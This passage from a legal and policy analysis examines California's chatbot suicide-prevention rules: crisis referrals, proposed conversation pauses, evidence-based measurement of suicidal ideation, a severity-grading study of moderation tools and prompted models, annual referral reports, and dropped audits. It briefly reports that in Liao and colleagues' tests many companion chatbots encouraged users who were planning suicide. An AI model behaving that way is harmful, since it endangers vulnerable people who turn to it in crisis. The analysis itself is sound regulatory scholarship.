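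AB 1988, by Assembly Member Gail Pellerin, would have required much more. The version before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in April 2026 applied when a user's statement reasonably indicated an intent or desire to harm themselves or others. Operators would have had to judge this from context, not from keywords alone. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have warned the user and displayed the 988 crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would have stopped the conversation until a human moderator reviewed the messages and decided what to do under the operator's policy. An earlier version required a 20-minute pause but no human review.

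The Assembly passed the bill, but Pellerin had three Senate committee hearings cancelled in June, the last on June 26. GovBuddy's record, verified on July 3, shows no later action. The legislative session ended on August 31, so the bill has almost certainly died. The bill also set no deadline for the moderator's review, so someone who wrote at three in the morning might have waited until staff arrived. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, nearly a dozen states now require suicide protocols, but none sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

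There is a case against ending the conversation at all. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a chatbot that abruptly breaks off can leave a distressed user feeling rejected or ashamed, and less willing to seek help again. They propose that the chatbot acknowledge the distress, explain its limits and help the user choose a next step. Their paper is a viewpoint based on counseling theory and user reports, so it does not show how often this harm occurs. By contrast, according to AB 1988's findings, pauses can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity, but that claim relied on research about crisis counseling, not chatbots.

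The right answer may depend on how the chatbot responds. If a companion tends to encourage a user who is planning suicide, as many did in Liao and colleagues' tests, stopping it is safer than letting it continue. The case for a pause is much weaker if the chatbot asks about safety and keeps urging the user to seek help.

Under Adam's Law, an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as long as this does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child streamlined access to 988 or another helpline, for example by connecting them through their device. The second option is closer to a warm handoff than displaying a phone number is, and an operator that chooses it does not have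 to tell a parent at that point. If the operator knows from the conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable.

The law also requires operators to tell in advance any child with a linked account that a parent may be notified. This is fair to the child, but it could lead some teenagers to hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot.

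## Measuring suicidal ideation and reporting to the state

Section 22603 requires operators to send the Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report. Subdivision (d) also requires them to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It does not require evidence for the rest of the protocol, such as the wording of the crisis referral or a decision to pause the chat.

### What the measurement duty requires

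The law does not define "evidence-based" or "measuring", and it names no instrument. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd (2026), lawyers at Davis Polk, point out that it offers no guidance on suitable methods. "Evidence-based" most likely means that someone has tested the method against a trustworthy standard, such as clinicians' judgments, and the results support using it. An untested list of trigger words would not qualify, but it might if the operator had checked it against a sample of conversations and it had done well.

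"Measuring" is less clear, and could mean counting how many users express suicidal thoughts or grading how serious those thoughts are. Counting fits the bill's history, because the July 2025 version required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation. The final version dropped that number and limits the report to what the section lists, so an operator must measure suicidal ideation but does not have to report the result to the state.

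It is also unclear when the duty to use evidence-based measurement took effect. Subdivision (a) starts the annual report on July 1, 2027, and subdivisions (b) and (c) start then too because they concern that report. Subdivision (d), which contains the measurement duty, has no date and does not mention the report. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* treats measurement as part of the report, which implies a 2027 start. Lisson and colleagues describe measurement alongside the protocol duty, before they turn to the reports, which implies a start date of January 1, 2026.

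The earlier date seems right because the legislature wrote a delay into (a) and could have written one into (d). Since January 2026, operators have also had to recognize suicidal thoughts in order to make crisis referrals. An operator could answer that (d) sits in a section about reports and has no purpose until reports begin, but the reports don't include the measurement, which weakens that argument.

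### The Columbia scale and chat messages

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to grade suicidal thoughts and behavior, is the obvious candidate for an evidence-based method. In an interview, the clinician asks whether the person has wished to be dead or thought about suicide, and then about method, intent and plans. The clinician also asks about past attempts and preparations. Different grades call for different responses. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) explains that passive thoughts call for engagement and safety planning, while someone considering a method needs prompt evaluation and help to keep the means out of reach.

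The scale depends on asking questions, but a detector has only what the user chose to write. Someone who writes "I wish I wasn't here" may have a plan they haven't mentioned. A clinician would ask about a plan, but a detector can only record a passive wish. The detector may also have no information about the person's history, and a bereavement or a night of drinking can change the risk within hours.

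A chatbot could ask the scale's questions itself, but the operator would still need a way to decide whom to ask. From July 2027, Adam's Law (chaptered text on GovBuddy) will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from attempting to diagnose a child's mental health, with an exception for regulated medical devices. An operator whose chatbot used the scale with children would then have to argue that screening does not count as diagnosis.

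### How well current tools grade severity

Krishnan and colleagues tested how well automated tools can grade written posts without an interview. They collected 516 posts over one week in May 2026 from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Kim, a psychiatrist, graded each post on four levels that follow the Columbia scale.

| Level | What the post shows | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide with no sign of personal risk, such as worry about someone else | 127 |
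| Ideation | Hopelessness or a passive wish not to exist, with no plan | 54 |
| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts with signs of action, such as considering a method | 123 |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or another acute crisis | 212 |

Suicidal ideation in the usual sense covers both the Ideation and Behavior levels. The Attempt level includes people who describe a past attempt as well as people in immediate danger, so an operator can't identify who needs urgent help from that level alone.

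OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers use to flag harmful content, gives each post several self-harm scores. The researchers converted these scores into the four levels. The tool scored 0.860 at separating high severity (Behavior and Attempt) from low, but only 0.395 at assigning the right level. Among the models prompted with clinical definitions of each level, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best at assigning the right one, scoring 0.562.

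All three figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision (the share of posts the tool places in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of posts belonging there that the tool finds). A low value for either lowers the score. The 0.860 is the F1 score for the high-severity group. The other two figures are macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each of the four levels, so a tool that does well only on the most common level gets a poor macro F1.

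The 0.860 is less impressive than it looks, because 335 of the 516 posts were high severity and a rule that called every post high severity would have scored 0.787. The moderation tool often graded posts too high, placing 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level. An operator that relied on these grades would treat many people with passive thoughts as emergencies. No method did well on the Ideation level, where the best F1 was 0.324.

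Kim graded the posts and also wrote the grading rules and the clinical prompt, so the prompted models may have scored better partly because they were following Kim's view of severity. Kim wrote the rules and the prompt before grading any posts, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Two other psychiatrists graded 20 of the posts and never differed from Kim by more than one level, but only Kim graded the other 496. The researchers also chose by hand the cut-offs that turned the moderation scores into levels, and better cut-offs might narrow the gap.

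The Reddit posts differ from chatbot conversations, and since they all came from a crisis forum, they can't be used to estimate how often a tool would raise a false alarm over ordinary chat. Some indication comes from a second test of 405 single sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which did not refer to suicide. The moderation tool rated too many of the milder sentences as severe, so its score for separating high from low severity fell to between 0.40 and 0.43.

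The same method can also improve results on one kind of text and worsen them on another. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering lowered its macro F1 on the Reddit posts from 0.562 to 0.435, but raised its accuracy on the short sentences from 72.1% to 76.5%. An operator therefore can't assume that a method with good published results will work on its own users' messages.

The study is a good reason not to treat an off-the-shelf flag as a measure of severity, but it does not establish which methods satisfy subdivision (d). An operator's best evidence would be a test on its own conversations. Clinicians would grade a sample that includes plenty of ordinary chat, and the operator would record missed cases and false alarms. Lisson and colleagues advise companies to document the evidence behind their protocols. Cost is a weak reason not to run a better detector, since grading 1,000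 posts with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.05.

### What the annual report contains

From July 1, 2027, an operator must report three things each year:

- the number of crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

The report may not contain anything else, including identifiers or personal information about users. It therefore omits the number of users, their ages, the severity of their suicidal thoughts and what happened after a referral. The Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from the reports on its website. Lisson and colleagues state that operators must publish this data themselves, but the law assigns that task to the office.

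The report required by the enacted law covers less than the bill's supporters expected. It counts the operator's referrals rather than users' suicidal thoughts, and it does not separate minors from adults. A press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office had described annual reporting on "the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation". The California State Association of Psychiatrists, quoted in the Senate Rules Committee's final analysis, had welcomed a duty to report suicidal ideation detected among minors.

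Concern about free speech probably explains part of the change. The July version would have required operators to report how often users expressed suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary compared this requirement with a California law that made social media platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked key parts of that law. The committee considered SB 243's reporting duty more limited, but noted that Padilla was interested in narrowing it.

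The duty to report a count of the operator's own notices should be easier to defend, because the count reveals less about what people said. The duty to describe protocols for prohibiting certain responses may be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because it requires a company to explain its rules on what its chatbot can say, and the court in *X Corp.* objected to forced disclosure of editorial policies.

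### Why the first report needs records from 2026

An operator that files its first report on July 1, 2027, needs a count of its referrals for the preceding calendar year, January 1 to December 31, 2026. If it started counting only when reporting began, it would have no count for that year.

An annual duty "beginning July 1, 2027" more naturally calls for a report in 2027, but the law sets no filing deadline, so an operator might argue that it can wait until early 2028 and report its 2027 referrals. An operator without a log may be able to rebuild the count from any conversations it has kept. A log need only record the date of each referral, with no names or messages.

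Operators also have to decide what to count. If a banner with a hotline number stays on the screen for ten messages, that could be one referral or ten. Banners are easy to log, but when a chatbot gives the referral in its own words, as Inflection's Pi does, the operator may have to search transcripts to find it. The law also doesn't specify whether a company with users across the country should count all its referrals or only those to Californians.

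The state has not yet answered these questions. The California Department of Public Health said in *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth Amid Changes to Access* (2025) that it would review the data "for further policy recommendations". It also plans to track and share what kind of suicide prevention guidance chatbot platforms give and how often. No reporting form or guidance for operators was publicly known by early December 2026, about seven months before reporting begins.

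The office may not examine the reports closely. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, the department expected its existing staff to collect and publish the data. Section 22603 gives the office no power to reject a report or penalize an operator that fails to send one. A missing report will also rarely cause the injury that a private suit requires. State law allows the department to set up the office but does not require it to, and the Assembly Committee on Health warned in April 2026 that the office could close or become part of another department.

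### What referral counts can and cannot show

Even an accurate referral count is hard to interpret, because suicidal ideation is rare among users and detectors make mistakes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put this at about 1.2 million, based on 800 million weekly users. The 0.15% excludes people who express only passive thoughts, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

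Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users in a week, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) express suicidal ideation. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of those 1,500 people. Its specificity is 99%, so it does not flag 99% of everyone else. The sensitivity and specificity are assumptions, not measurements of any company's system.

The detector correctly flags 1,350 people and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. In total it flags 11,335 people, of whom only 12% expressed suicidal ideation. If specificity rises to 99.9%, false alarms fall to about 1,000 and the total flagged falls to about 2,350. The table also includes a worse detector that finds half of the people who express suicidal ideation.

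| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 | 150 |
| 50% | 99% | 750 | 9,985 | 10,735 | 750 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | about 2,350 | 150 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 750 | about 1,000 | about 1,750 | 750 |

If each flag leads to one referral, the operators in the first two rows would report nearly the same number of referrals, although one misses five times as many people as the other. The operators in the first and third rows find the same people, but one would report almost five times as many referrals. In these examples, false alarms affect the total more than the number of people in distress does.

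The public can't use referral counts to rank operators by safety or to estimate how common suicidal ideation is among their users. A high count could result from many users in distress, an oversensitive detector or a deliberate choice to refer people whenever in doubt. The reports also don't include the number of users, so readers can't calculate a rate, and the yearly total counts each referral of the same person separately.

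Even so, a companion app with millions of users that reports almost no referrals very likely has a protocol that does not work. One operator's counts from year to year could also show a real change if its detector, counting rules and number of users stayed about the same. The office could make comparisons easier by asking operators to explain, as part of their detection protocols, how they count referrals and what error rates they have measured. Error rates are a natural part of describing how a detection protocol works, though an operator might object that they are not on the list of permitted contents.

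### The audits that the legislature dropped

The July 2025 version of SB 243 would also have required regular audits of operators by an independent third party and a free public summary of the results. TechNet and other trade groups objected that the audits and reports would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that large developers already had systems to detect suicidal ideation and probably tracked how often these flagged a user. It added that audits would stop companies from "grading their own homework". The legislature removed the audit requirement before the final votes in September.

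Without audits, nobody outside the company has to check that the referral count is right or that the operator follows its published protocol. An auditor with access to conversations could also have estimated how many people the detector missed, which can't be determined from a referral count. But the draft required audits of compliance with the bill, which would not necessarily have included that estimate. It also set no acceptable error rate and did not define "evidence-based", so auditors would have had to interpret the term themselves.

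Dropping the audits saved small operators the most relative to their revenue, because a two-person company with a companion app would have needed regular audits just as OpenAI would. Exempting small companies would have spared them that expense while keeping the audits for the services with the most users. Losing the July version's count of how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide may matter more than losing the audits. That count would have measured the product's behavior, and a high number would have been a clear warning.

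Adam's Law brings back independent audits, but only for child safety. Operators that allow children must have their first audit by January 1, 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and then one every two years. Auditors must describe the testing behind an operator's safety measures, including its crisis protocol for children. The operator must publish a high-level summary, but the full report goes to the Attorney General and stays confidential. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and this exemption probably covers most companies that offer only companion apps. The audits do not cover services that exclude children, the protocol for adults, or the referral counts under section 22603, which Adam's Law leaves unchanged.
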